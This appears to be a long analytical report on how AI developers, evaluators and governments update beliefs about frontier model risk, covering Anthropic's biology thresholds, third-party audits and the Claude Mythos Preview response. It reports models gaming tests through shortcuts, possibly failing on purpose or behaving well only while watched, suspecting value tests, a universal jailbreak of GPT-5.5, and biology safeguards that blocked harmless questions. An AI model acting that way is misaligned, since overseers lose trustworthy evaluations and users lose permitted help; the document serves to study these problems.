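By 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest models as having crossed the lower threshold, which it now called CB-1. A model crosses CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It was harder to decide whether a model had crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if it can do the work of the rare experts needed to develop such a weapon.

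Anthropic releases its top model in two forms. The public gets Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards, and vetted users can get Claude Mythos, which has fewer. Anthropic made these three decisions about successive versions:

| Version | What testers observed | Conclusion on CB-2 | What Anthropic did | Error a critic could allege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | Without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers | Not crossed, but less clear than for earlier models | Sent many of the public's biology questions to a weaker model | Conservatism in the verdict, overreaction in the blocking |
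| Mythos 5.1 (September) | It fell short of experts in judgment and ideas | Not crossed, with "some uncertainty" | Kept the same biology safeguards for the public | Conservatism, from too few experts and too little testing |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | It saved experts more time, but their plans still scored low on feasibility | Not crossed | Kept strong public safeguards and vetted access | Conservatism, from judging each small step separately |

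Anthropic called the June verdict "a much less clear judgment" than those on previous models. In July it reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5, which it considered no more capable overall than Fable 5.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the September decision, agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but considered the evidence thin. Anthropic had relied mostly on the judgments of experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons. In one automated test on designing RNA sequences, the model could use a million tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. A model that fails with few resources might succeed with more, so its failure should count for less.

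*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results for November's decision from the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests. Participants used Mythos 5.2 on demanding tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were.

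The time saved nearly doubled, but that is weak evidence about CB-2, because a model could speed up reading and computation without replacing a rare expert's judgment. Suppose the time saving is 1.5 times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it hasn't, and the low feasibility scores are a quarter as likely. If the two results are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 0.375, and someone who put the probability of a crossing at 15% should lower it to about 6%. Staff could be right to become less worried even though the time saved rose sharply.

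Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but doubted that Anthropic's method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. He also wanted to know what result would have led to a different verdict. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three companies' 2025 reports stated concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusion. Without such a statement, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that updates only slightly is correct or stubborn.

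To illustrate his worry about gradual progress, suppose each of four upgrades has a 10% chance of taking a model over the threshold if the previous ones did not. Before anyone looks at test results, the latest model has a 34% chance of being over the threshold. Reassuring test results should lower this estimate, but staff who ask only whether the latest upgrade crossed the threshold would start from 10% and end with an estimate that is too low.

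### Pressures to move too little

The burden of proof affects how much evidence a company needs before it acts. Anthropic's 2025 rule required it to show that a model was well below a threshold, and under that rule a verdict as unclear as June's might have been enough to trigger the next level of protection. But the company had adopted a new policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the new policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. That makes sense when many of the tests have become too easy for the models, but it also gives staff more room to explain away a bad result.

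Anthropic also reworded its CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier text focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, but the new standard looks harder to meet. Someone who gave a model a 30% chance of meeting the old description and a 10% chance of meeting the new one would report a lower probability after the change without having learned anything about the model.

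Developers also tend to replace tests once models do well on them. Ho and Berg found that most public biology tests had quickly become too easy. They argue that a low score is a good sign but a high one is highly ambiguous. It can be rational to update less on a high score than on a low one. If 95% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones score high, a high score raises a 10% probability that a model is dangerous only to 15%, while a low score cuts it to 1.4%.

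But small increases add up. After high scores on three independent tests of this kind, the probability should be 31%. A company that dismisses each high score as inconclusive and moves on to a harder test will keep its estimate at 10%. If the tests overlap, as biology quizzes often do, the correct probability is between 10% and 31%.

Ho and Berg note that developers may also gain commercially from testing or reporting too little, because a bad result brings extra safeguards and delays. Critics have accused Anthropic of loosening its commitments. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 the company promised to define the fourth level of its safety system by the time it reached the third. In 2025 it put Opus 4 under third-level protections and said it had ruled out the need for the fourth, which it had not publicly defined. A spokesperson replied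 that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even so, outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has ruled out a level it hasn't publicly defined.

### Pressures to move too far

A rule that developers must treat a model as dangerous when they are in doubt can also lead people to forget the doubt. In June and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" its models as having CB-1 capabilities, which described how it would act rather than what the models could do. In September, it wrote that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have those capabilities. The change may reflect stronger evidence. But if staff or readers gradually come to mistake a precaution for a finding, they will become more confident that a model has the capabilities without any new evidence.

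Caution can also lead developers to block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned the June safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The company acknowledged that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of blocked biology questions as sometimes comically broad.

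In August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for research or weapons. The cut doesn't show that Anthropic had overestimated the danger in June, because a company can remove blocks without changing its view of the danger if it finds that most of the questions they stop are harmless.

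*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that Anthropic added the June safeguards because of both thresholds, although it had concluded that the model crossed only one. The post proposes intermediate warning levels, based on how far a model removes the main obstacles to making a weapon. A company could then respond to a moderate rise in risk without deciding whether the model had crossed the final threshold.

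Developers may also overstate risk to gain publicity. In its June announcement, Anthropic warned that its new model could cause serious damage without safeguards and described it as more capable than any model it had made generally available. Readers may suspect that such warnings are partly advertising and discount them somewhat. The safeguards are harder to dismiss this way because they use computing power and frustrate paying customers.

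### When a model recognizes the test

A reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety if the model may have recognized that it was being tested. A model could hide a dangerous ability by failing on purpose, or hide harmful tendencies by behaving well until the test was over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its safety case that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

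Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always gets a clean result. A dangerous one gets a clean result 20% of the time if it doesn't recognize the test, and always if it does. The value of a clean result then depends on how often dangerous models recognize the test:

| Chance that a dangerous model recognizes the test | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of danger after a clean result |
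|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 6.3% |
| 90% | 0.92 | 9.3% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, passing the test provides no reassurance, because every model passes it. Alarming results are still strong evidence of danger in this example, because no safe model produces one. An evaluator who discounts good results but takes bad ones at face value may therefore be updating correctly.

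Staff should also revise old conclusions when they learn more about whether models recognize tests. Suppose they assumed that models never recognized the test and estimated a 2.2% chance that the model was dangerous, then learned that dangerous models would recognize the test half the time. They should raise their estimate to 6.3%, even though the model has done nothing new. With a break-even point of 5%, that increase would justify safeguards they had previously decided against. Staff underreact if they keep the old figure and overreact if they discard the clean result and return to 10%.

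How much evaluators should discount a clean result depends on what a dangerous model would do if it recognized the test, which is hard to observe. If a safe model recognizes a test and behaves as it would have anyway, its clean result is not misleading. When a model often mentions being tested, evaluators learn that it can recognize tests, but they still have to estimate how often recognition would change a dangerous model's behavior. They also cannot assume that a model has failed to notice a test just because it never mentions it.

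### What Anthropic's staff expect

Developers' staff may also start with different expectations from the people who judge their decisions. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff, and only 39% of the public, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while employed members of the public said 28%.

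These figures do not show that either group updated badly. The 91% is the share of staff who expect the discovery, so it isn't a probability, and a single survey can't measure how beliefs changed. Staff may have good evidence that the public lacks, because they use the models intensively and see new ones early. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and employees may have financial reasons to be optimistic.

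Different priors can also lead people to disagree about the same test. Before testing Opus 4, Anthropic expected its models to reach the lower biology threshold soon. An outsider who expected slower progress could have accepted every test result and still thought the company was too concerned.

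## Outside auditors and what companies did with their findings

Government institutes, universities and specialist organizations also test leading AI models and publish many of their results. If developers underreact to evidence, it might show most clearly in how they respond to bad news from outsiders. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues compared evaluators' findings with companies' public responses.

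### Counting findings and responses

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 as adverse, meaning empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard according to AI developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

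They then checked whether each company had made a specific and proportionate response, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the response publicly and explicitly credit the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

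Because the hazards come from the developers' own frameworks, companies can't easily object that outsiders judged them by someone else's standard. But the study defines a response so strictly that a company would count as not having responded if it retrained a model because of an outside finding and announced the change without mentioning the evaluator. Some companies also had little time to respond, since reports from August 2026 had been out for less than four months when the study appeared.

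### What silence can mean

A company that says nothing about a finding may have disbelieved it, which could be conservatism. It may also have already known about the problem, fixed it quietly, or accepted the finding and judged the risk tolerable.

Of the 179 findings, 25 received a public response and 154 did not. The share that companies acted on could be anywhere from 14%, if they did nothing about the 154, to 100%, if they privately fixed them all. If they privately fixed half, they would have acted on 102 findings, or 57%, but nobody knows whether half is the right figure.

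One way to judge these scenarios is by how secretive the companies would have to be. In the 57% scenario, they publicly credited only 25 of 102 fixes, about a quarter. If they credited half of their fixes, they acted on just 28% of the findings. To have acted on 90%, they must have credited fewer than one fix in six.

Companies plausibly leave many fixes out of what they publish. Describing a fix can show attackers where to look, and companies have no general duty to credit evaluators. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it reports outside assessors' findings "where possible and relevant". *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, warns that it probably underestimates what companies do because it relies on public documents. It also notes that a company may acknowledge a risk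 without having dealt with it.

A company's silence about a single finding from an outside evaluator is weak evidence that it did nothing about the finding. Suppose companies credit the evaluator in 30% of the cases where they act, and never when they don't. Silence is then certain if the company did nothing and 70% likely if it acted, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. An observer who initially thought action and inaction equally likely should raise the probability that the company did nothing from 50% to 59%. If companies had to report every fix, silence would show that the company had not acted.

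Companies may well have already known about many of the problems that outside auditors reported. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. If a developer's staff have already found a weakness, an outside report of it has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should hardly change their beliefs. The developer would still need a reason for not fixing the weakness.

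The 86% shows how rarely an outsider can confirm that a company responded. It is not a rate of conservatism, because the study looked at companies' public responses and not at their beliefs. The Belfer Center researchers similarly conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that others can attribute and verify.

Researchers who compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance concluded that formal procedures for response and follow-up would help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside reviewers who work inside AI companies, suggests that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt, who is responsible for each and by what date, and then post progress updates. If developers also had to explain why they rejected a recommendation, readers could tell whether they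 had disputed the finding or ignored it.

Some fixes are too sensitive to publish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full findings to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. The oversight body could then check whether a company that published no fix had made one.

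### When a company doubts the result

No AI company appears to have published a reply to the Belfer Center study. But six months earlier, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had set out reasons to question an outside result. A score can be too high because the model exploited a flaw in the scoring or had seen the answers in training, or too low because the model refused to answer, the task was impossible or the model failed on purpose. The score also depends on the harness (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work) and on how much computing the evaluator pays for. In one cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a tenfold larger budget improved performance by up to 59%.

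METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows that such doubts can be justified. The first results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate was about 6 hours. The difference is slightly more than one doubling, or more than four months of progress if horizons double every four months. A company would have been right to wait for the review before reacting, even though waiting would have looked stubborn.

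Evaluators and companies can still introduce a bias if they check alarming results harder than reassuring ones. Suppose one in five results of each kind is wrong, and staff investigate only the alarming ones. They will correct the false alarms but miss the false reassurances, so their overall picture will be too optimistic even if every correction was sound. OpenAI's advice, as written, does not have this bias, since much of it concerns tests that make a model look weaker than it is.

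In a second case, the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that defeated the model's protections on all the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. The institute also built a custom harness that reused the method automatically over many steps. In its post, OpenAI describes the finding and agrees that evaluators should test safeguards against the strongest credible attack, but it does not describe a fix.

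That post would not count as a response under the Belfer Center's definition, because agreeing with a finding isn't a mitigation. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness and documented the fix elsewhere, or not at all. The post is fairly good evidence that OpenAI believed the result, but poor evidence about what it did. The Opus 4 launch was almost the reverse, because Anthropic's safeguards were public and its beliefs were hard to infer.

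### How financial auditors revise their beliefs

Outside evaluators can also misjudge evidence. The closest measurements come from experiments with financial auditors, most of which tested a model by the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn. Their belief-adjustment model describes a person who takes the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it after each new piece of evidence. If s is how strong the evidence seems, on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple version of the model is:

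after evidence in favor: new belief = old belief + s × (1 − old belief)

after evidence against: new belief = old belief − s × old belief

Favorable evidence closes part of the gap between a person's current belief and certainty, while unfavorable evidence removes part of the current belief. So the more strongly someone believes a claim, the more unfavorable evidence lowers that belief and the less favorable evidence raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

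As an example, an auditor is 50% sure that a model is safe and gets one clean result and one alarm, each with a strength of 0.5. Starting from 50%, evidence of this strength has the effect of a likelihood ratio of 3, so for a Bayesian the two results would cancel out:

| Order of results | After the first | After the second | Bayesian's final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result, then alarm | 75% | 37.5% | 50% |
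| Alarm, then clean result | 25% | 62.5% | 50% |

The auditor sees the same evidence in both rows, but the final beliefs differ by 25 percentage points. The later result always has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. In the first row, the fall from 75% to 37.5% would require a likelihood ratio of 5 against safety, but the same alarm would have implied a ratio of only 3 if it had come first. In this version of the model, the gap between the two orders equals the product of the two results' strengths, here 0.5 × 0.5, whatever the starting belief.

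If all the evidence points the same way, the order doesn't matter. Two clean results with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 raise the auditor's confidence from 50% to 80% in either order, passing through 75% if the stronger result comes first and 60% if the weaker one does.

The model also implies that confident people overreact to bad news. An auditor who is 90% sure that a model is safe would drop to 45% after the same alarm, as if the alarm had a likelihood ratio of 11. After a clean result, the auditor would rise to 95%, as if the ratio were about 2. This is the opposite of clinging to a favored view. Ba and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment with balls and bags, where people overreacted to evidence for the less likely bag.

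In 1988 Alison and Robert Ashton tested an earlier version of the model on experienced auditors in simple, well-defined settings, and the results matched its predictions. The auditors also revised their beliefs more after contradicting evidence than after supporting evidence. This isn't necessarily an error, because a Bayesian who is 75% confident should become 25 points less confident after contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, but only 15 points more confident after supporting evidence of the same strength.

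Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, used more realistic audit scenarios in four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. The evidence was all positive or all negative in two experiments, where its order had no significant effect, and mixed in the other two. In one of the mixed-evidence experiments, only auditors who stated their belief after each piece of evidence showed a recency effect. In the other, auditors who stated their belief only at the end showed it too.

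Like the martingale check, this kind of experiment can reveal an error even when no one knows the right answer. If two groups see the same evidence in different orders and reach different conclusions, at least one group is wrong, provided the order carries no information. But the experiment can't show whether auditors react too much or too little overall, because two groups that both ignored half of the evidence could still agree.

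Experience may not protect auditors from recency effects. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) reports that experienced auditors were less prone to them, but Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, found that the effect seemed no smaller among experienced auditors than among others. Skepticism about evidence may help more. In *Professional skepticism and auditor judgment*, auditors who scored higher on traits related to examining evidence overweighted contrasting information less when it arrived piece by piece. Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005) reviewed the field in *Belief Revision in Accounting*. They described some of its results as mixed and noted that most studies had examined one factor at a time, ignoring interactions between factors.

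### How far this applies to AI auditors

An AI evaluator, like a financial auditor, gathers mixed evidence about an organization's claims over days or weeks and must reach a conclusion. The error they are most likely to share is giving too much weight to the latest results. An evaluator who finds a serious failure on Monday and gets clean results for the rest of the week may end up more reassured than one who sees the same results in reverse order.

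The order of AI tests is often informative. OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as candidates for the final release. If tests of an early version raised concern and the final version tested clean, OpenAI may have fixed the fault, so the later result deserves more weight. Favoring the later result is an error only to the extent that the evaluator would discount the earlier one without such a reason.

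AI evaluators also usually write their conclusions once, at the end. They shouldn't assume that waiting protects them, because Tubbs and colleagues found mixed results.

Financial auditors also know much more than AI evaluators about what is normal. They can compare decades of company accounts, and they often learn later whether they missed a serious misstatement. AI evaluators test models that change every few months, and the catastrophes they look for have mostly never happened. This could lead them to rely too much on the latest result, because they have little else to go on, or to trust all results too little.

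Evaluators' reports give some hints about how they handle conflicting evidence. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task, so it did not appear to be failing on purpose. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its values, compared with none in a control condition. Apollo published both results, although the second weakened the reassurance from the first.

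Such a report shows what evaluators considered relevant, but not how far they changed their minds. Nobody appears to have published a study that records AI auditors' probabilities before and after each result. Organizers could collect them in a blind exercise by planting a fault in some models, giving auditors the same test results in different orders, and asking after each result how likely the model is to have the fault. Comparing the orders would show whether auditors gave too much weight to recent results. Because the organizers would know which models had the fault, they could also measure underreaction and overreaction.

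### Who pays for the evaluations

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that people question the field's independence. Aswad (2026) questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

Evaluators' funding is one source of concern. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly in different developers' system cards. Some receive funding from developers they help evaluate. The rest of the field's money comes largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders, and is more concentrated than chance would produce. The Future of Life Institute reported in November 2025 that Google DeepMind pays outside evaluators for their time. DeepMind's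 own experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports, so even unbiased evaluators would not have made the final judgment.

An evaluator who depends on a developer's money could engage in motivated updating, accepting good news and looking for reasons to doubt bad news. Suppose such an evaluator starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous and uses the test from the first section, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. If the evaluator gives clean results full weight and alarms half weight, a clean result correctly lowers the probability to 2.7%, but an alarm raises it only to 18% instead of 31%. On average, the probability falls from 10% to 6.7% after the test, and researchers could detect this drift if evaluators recorded their probabilities.

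Nobody seems to have shown that being paid by a developer makes evaluators underreact to bad news. Data on funding can't show it, because developers may pay the evaluators they consider most competent, and a paid evaluator may see confidential evidence that justifies a milder conclusion. An evaluator might also believe the bad news fully but write a softer report to keep a client, which would distort their public statements but not their beliefs.

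Incentives can also favor alarming results. Evaluators get more attention and work if people think AI is dangerous, and a philanthropy that exists to reduce AI risk may find alarming results more interesting. Casper, who led the Belfer Center study, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes rigorous outside audits and whose other contributors include staff of METR and Apollo. Readers would want to know about a comparable connection if a developer's employee had done the counting, although Casper's doesn't make the study's count wrong.

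Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to observe a waiting period when they move between industry and auditing. They recommend standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a favorable auditor. They also call for an urgent search for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Control over publication may matter as much as money. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses some terms under which a developer could keep adverse findings private and reveal only that a review had taken place. This option makes companies more willing to take part, but it changes how readers should interpret a statement that says only that a review occurred.

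Suppose a developer uses the clause for half of all alarms and, for reasons of confidentiality, for a tenth of clean results. If the test again raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, a dangerous model leads to a bare statement 42% of the time and a safe one 18% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 2.3, so a reader who started at 10% should move to about 21%. A reader who ignores the statement underreacts, and one who finds it reassuring updates in the wrong direction.

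METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it confidential information and let it publish without their approval. The published version still left out some supporting context, and METR did not mark each omission. Readers can be more confident that the developers did not suppress the report's conclusions, but they can't fully check how strongly the evidence supported those conclusions.

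## Officials and governments after evidence and incidents

Government officials respond to much of the same evidence as developers and auditors, but they often get it later and in summary. The best experiments on how officials revise their beliefs concern schools, cash transfers and taxes rather than AI. They are still a useful guide, because officials reading AI evaluations also have to decide how much weight to give a result.

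### How officials read studies

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They asked how much a program such as free school meals would raise enrollment from 90%, and had participants assign probabilities to a range of answers. Participants then saw hypothetical study results, one of which was two percentage points above or below what they had expected, and answered again.

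When someone is estimating a quantity, and both the prior and the study's error follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule becomes a weighted average. The new estimate moves from the old one toward the study's result by this fraction of the distance:

weight on the study = prior variance / (prior variance + study variance)

Suppose an official's prior has a standard deviation of one percentage point. A study with a standard error of half a point should get a weight of 80%, and one with a standard error of two points should get 20%. An official who gives both studies 50% underreacts to the precise one and overreacts to the imprecise one.

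Vivalt and Coville found signs that people give good news more weight than bad news, although the result was statistically significant in only one of their three main tests. Participants gave good news 17 percentage points more weight in the analysis that allowed for noisy answers. In the analysis that kept only weights between zero and 100%, the gap was 8 points and could have been due to chance. The median participant also updated more than the precision of the results justified.

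These habits had a modest effect on estimates and a larger one on confidence. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, a person with these habits would expect a gain of 4.5 points, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide, while a Bayesian would expect 4.1 points, with a range 3.2 points wide. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, despite knowing less about the programs, but the two groups' biases did not differ significantly.

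Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran a similar experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. The officials estimated how much an early childhood program would raise test scores, then learned the result of one of four real trials. On average, they put about a third of the weight on the trial result and two-thirds on their prior estimate. But 28% did not change their estimate, 15% moved away from the result and 13% overshot it. Some of this is rounding, because the officials could answer only in steps of 0.1 standard deviations.

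The average weight of one third could be too high or too low, because nobody asked the officials how sure they were before they saw the evidence. Their response to sample size is more informative. One trial had 1,420 participants and another had 130, so by the formula above, the ratio of study weight to prior weight should have been about 11 times as high for the larger trial, but it was only 1.8 times as high. Both experiments suggest that officials pay too little attention to precision. The evidence that they give good news more weight than bad is mixed, since Hjort and colleagues found no sign of this bias.

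In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether officials act on research findings. They invited a random half of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute talk about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. In the control group, 32% of towns were using such reminders 15 to 24 months later, and attending the talk raised that chance by 10 percentage points. Officials can therefore act on research, at least when the policy is cheap and uncontroversial, but most proposals for controlling AI are both expensive and controversial.

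US federal employees also responded weakly to the size of a program's benefits. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked them the most they would pay for hypothetical programs that differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and what kind of outcome they changed. The participants were 192 employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

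A 1% increase in a program's impact raised the value officials placed on it by only about 0.33%. At that rate, they would value a program with ten times the impact only about twice as much. Officials may care about launching a program as well as about how many people it helps, so this isn't purely a failure of belief. But when Toma and Bell showed two programs side by side, the increase in value rose from 0.33% to 0.59%. The display contained no new facts about either program, so part of the problem was the difficulty of judging a number in isolation. An official who reads that a model completed 22 steps of a simulated attack might likewise need to see the previous model's score to judge the result.

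Officials are much more sensitive to how large a result looks than to the method or sample size behind it. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed 1,713 local government employees pairs of invented program evaluations with randomly chosen features. Changing the result from no effect to a large effect made them 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program. Changing the method from focus groups to a randomized experiment added 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, and raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2 points.

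This is close to what Griffin and Tversky proposed about the strength and weight of evidence. Participants even rated the same study methods as more trustworthy when the effect was large. Only 0.7% of those invited took part, so these effects may be larger or smaller among officials in general.

Describing a large effect as a percentage change, rather than in percentage points, also made a recommendation more likely, by more than 10 percentage points. TIME used the more persuasive format in its headline about AI making pandemics five times more likely. The same forecast could be described as a rise of 1.2 percentage points, and an official should respond the same way to both descriptions.

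### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed millions of people what language models could do. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials about six months before the release and 504 about six months after it.

| Share of officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
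| AI should be regulated (all) | 56% | 74% |
| AI should be regulated (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI should be regulated (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall impact until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

If both waves were random samples, the rise in support for regulation is about six standard errors, so sampling error is a poor explanation. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences during that year. Rival chatbots, image generators and GPT-4, a much more capable OpenAI model, all appeared between the surveys.

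Support for regulation is a policy preference, and it can rise without any change in how dangerous someone thinks AI is. An official who always thought advanced AI would need rules might have opposed them in 2022 because such systems seemed decades away. Answers to the question about AI's impact until 2100 are closer to a measure of belief. ChatGPT was strong evidence that capable AI was arriving sooner than most people thought, but much weaker evidence about whether AI's effects over the rest of the century would be good or bad. Officials who became more pessimistic mainly because of the chatbot probably overreacted, though the shift may have been reasonable if they had also heard new arguments about the risks.

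Hatz and colleagues expect further jumps in support as AI advances. Carlsmith's question about predictable updating applies to any official who shares that expectation. Such an official should ask which future demonstration would change their mind and whether they already expect to see it.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. It said the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. It gave a small group of companies access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before other developers had similar models.

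The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to a meeting about the risk. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then told Fox News that there was "definitely a sense of urgency".

The meeting was a less sudden and forceful reaction to one company's claims than it looks. Officials had more time and information than the dates suggest, because Anthropic had briefed senior federal officials privately before the announcement, according to Notice & Comment's legal analysis, *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The meeting was also easy to hold, because many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. It produced no rules, written record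 or public statement.

Other authorities responded within days. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's major banks on April 10. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported on April 13 that British regulators would discuss Mythos at meetings in the next two weeks. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) reported that the European Central Bank planned to ask banks about the model in its regular talks with their staff, without calling a special meeting of top managers.

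US officials may seem the most worried of these authorities only because they had heard from Anthropic directly, and the European Central Bank may seem the least worried only because it thought its ordinary contacts were fast enough. Even an official who thinks a serious attack on a bank is very unlikely should warn of it if the warning has almost no downside and could prevent the attack.

Public reassurance is just as hard to interpret. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that, after a meeting on April 22, a group convened by the Bank of England declared the financial sector "prepared". The group may have reviewed the banks' defenses and found them adequate, but banks and their regulators also have reasons to appear calm. In May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury jointly set out steps that firms should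 be taking, though the statement was not meant to add new expectations, according to HSF Kramer's *Fintech roundup 15 May 2026* (2026).

### What the tests of Mythos justified

Officials soon had evidence from a source other than Anthropic. The UK government's AI Security Institute published its own test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. No model could solve any challenges at that level before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

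The first complete attack was the more striking result, but on its own it is weaker evidence of an advance than it seems. Mythos succeeded in three of its ten attempts and Opus in none of its ten. If the two models had been equally able, all three successes would have gone to Mythos by chance about one time in ten. The difference in average steps and the results on separate challenges make a real improvement much more likely.

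The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The result therefore justified a large update about attacks on weakly defended systems and only a small one about attacks on well-defended systems.

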